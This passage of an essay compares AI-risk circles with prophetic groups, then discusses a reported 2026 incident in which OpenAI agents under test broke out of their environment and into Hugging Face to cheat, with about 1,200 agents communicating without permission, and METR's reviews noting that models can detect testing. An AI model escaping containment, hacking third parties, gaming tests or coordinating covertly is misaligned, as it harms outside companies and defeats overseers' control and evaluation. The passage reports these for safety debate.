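The post advises groups to tolerate a dissenter until well after expulsion seems justified, because if they expel the most extreme doubter, someone else becomes the oddball. One reader mentioned a remedy from American intelligence. When analysts reassessed Iran's nuclear programme in 2007, officials stopped pushing them towards unanimity and set up teams to attack the draft conclusions.

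Yudkowsky's historical examples have not held up well. His 2007 post cited the 1954 flood prophecy as described in *When Prophecy Fails*. After Kelly's archival study appeared in 2025, members of the forum LessWrong pointed out that the post depended on a discredited account. Yudkowsky also cited the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose numbers dipped after 1975. Doubters are not always the first to leave, as the departures from Leland Jensen's sect showed.

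When a group's less convinced members leave, the average conviction of those who remain rises. Some effective altruists have applied this idea, called evaporative cooling, to their own movement. In December 2022, a month after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, a post on the movement's forum argued that the movement was probably going through this process.

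A group can also become more extreme without losing anyone. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, describe people as "Credulous Bayesians", who learn from others but give too little weight to the chance that those others share a source, belong to an unrepresentative group or are seeking approval.

### AI-risk circles compared with prophetic groups

"AI-risk circles" here means the loose network of researchers, forecasters, donors and forum members who think AI may cause a catastrophe. The network has no membership list, so the comparison is rough.

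| Feature | Prophetic groups | AI-risk circles |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Messages that only the leader received, or the leader's reading of scripture | Published arguments, tests and code, though a few writers carry great weight and companies withhold some evidence |
| Dated claims | Often an exact day | Probabilities spread over years for AI's arrival, but often only "by 2100" for the catastrophe |
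| Cost of leaving | Friends, family and sometimes a home | Friends and sometimes a job, but nobody can expel a person from the whole network |
| Published dissent | Rare, and the Witnesses expelled some dissenters | Common, on the network's own forums |
| Income that depends on the belief | Mostly the leaders', while followers often lost money | Salaries and grants for many, though others earn more by not worrying |

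The difference is clearest in published dissent. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum reposted the full essay by Barnett and colleagues, encouraged by Yarrow Bouchard, who had caught the mistake in the LEAP survey. Publishing the essay did not amount to answering it, and one reply said only that Yudkowsky had anticipated the demand for empirical evidence years ago. Still, readers could see the whole objection, which Dorothy Martin's followers could not have done in her house.

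Leaving a group may be harder than it appears. *Changing Minds* (2026), an essay on how people revise beliefs, argues that opinions on contested subjects mainly signal group membership, so a person who changes one has in effect left the group. Someone who works for an AI safety organisation and lives with colleagues is in this position, though they can usually find other work in AI, often at higher pay.

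Financial interests can bias forecasts in different directions. Salon (2024) accused the people who warn most loudly of doom of having done more than anyone to start and sustain the AI race. Its example was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to groups that give such warnings, who calls AI by far the biggest risk of the century. Barnett and colleagues would find it awkward to conclude that automating work is likely to kill everyone. These interests don't settle who is right, but a forecast deserves more weight when it goes against the forecaster's interest.

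### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models, the agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated without permission.

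People interpreted the Hugging Face incident differently. The newsletter The Peak reported that influential figures were calling it the long-feared "warning shot". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and that the company had paused training. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that Altman's surprise baffled him, because people had been predicting this kind of incident for years. The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how mild the first case had been. Alexander answered that light rain from a hurricane's outermost cloud is no reason to expect a mild hurricane.

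Others thought the event was weak evidence about the goals of AI. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it disconcerting but stressed that it was an exercise without the usual guardrails. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, saw mainly a systems problem and wanted an account as dry as an air-crash report. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quoted the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who thought the announcement was obviously public relations. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejected that reading because OpenAI had lost control of its models and taken days to notice. Its author, who has a fiancé at Anthropic, disclosed this at the top.

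Two people can agree on the facts and on the initial chance of catastrophe and still revise their forecasts by different amounts. In this invented example, both start at 10%.

| View | Chance of such an incident by mid-2026 | Person who had doubted that AI would ever act this way | Person who had taken it for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will escape control, with catastrophic results | 90% | 10% → 25% | 10% → 14% |
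| AI will misbehave, but engineers will correct it in time | 60% | 40% → 68% | 90% → 86% |
| AI does only what people tell it to | 5% | 50% → 7% | 0% → 0% |

The break-in nearly rules out the view that AI does only what people tell it to, which the first person had considered 50% likely. It does much less to distinguish between the other two views. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks were ones already seen in existing systems, including *reward hacking* (cheating to get a high score). Agents that break into a company to cheat on a test fit that description fairly well, although the scale of the episode counts against the claim that AI has become dramatically more controllable.

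Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI risk at Redwood Research, warned worried people against claiming too much. He suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any training in good behaviour, in which case the event could not show that such training fails. Alexander replied that OpenAI had so far said only that the models lacked the filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI could settle the question, and the answer matters because the doom argument predicts the failure of safety training as an intermediate event.

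The aftermath made some of the most worried people more hopeful. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. Alexander calculated that the letter had raised Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by several percentage points. An incident can confirm that a danger is real and still lower the estimated chance of catastrophe because of how people react to it.

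OpenAI had come closest to saying in advance what such an event would mean. Under its safety policy, if a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. The policy nearly answers Alexander's question from the swine flu inquiry, since it specifies both the evidence and the response. Safety experts told Platformer that the models now seemed to meet the policy's definition, but OpenAI did not reply when Platformer asked whether they did. Altman's pause in training may have been the promised halt, but he did not say whether it covered one model or all of them.

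The break-in also comes close to meeting the test that the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration had named, which was a finding that AI could do things like copy itself or avoid shutdown. It does not quite match, so the sceptics would have to decide afterwards how much it counts. Few of the people who said they had expected the break-in all along seem to have said what they would have concluded if nothing like it had happened by 2028.

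### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes estimates of the danger from its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of disaster from its models acting on harmful goals as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2026) warned the following March that the company's safety tests might be weaker than they seemed, because models can notice when they are being tested. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" that August. Few prophets have publicly revised their forecasts on a regular schedule, but ratings like "low" are hard to score, and readers interpret them differently, as they do the IPCC's wording.

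On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

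Readers could take reassurance or alarm from the same verdict, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter put both halves of the verdict in a heading. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) explained why opinions of the company diverge. Anthropic looks good to people who think its methods can solve the problem, but if they can't, the outlook is grim for every company. A month earlier, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) had argued that METR was too close to the company to judge it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. If those ties make METR lenient, its agreement that the risk is low deserves less weight and its criticisms deserve more.

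Apparently nobody had said in public which verdict would change their forecast or their plans. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the problem is more basic, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about it that anyone can cleanly verify or refute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly answers this complaint by splitting the argument about harmful goals into eight numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, so a critic can at least say which one is wrong.

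Even a threshold set in advance can leave room for dispute. Anthropic defined an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, then revised the definition between its last two reports. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's mid-July models had been low. But after seeing private data, METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

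METR's main reason in October for thinking the risk was low will weaken as models improve, and benchmarks can show when that happens. Anthropic and METR could say now which benchmark results would mean this reason no longer holds, and what evidence about safeguards or training would have to replace it.
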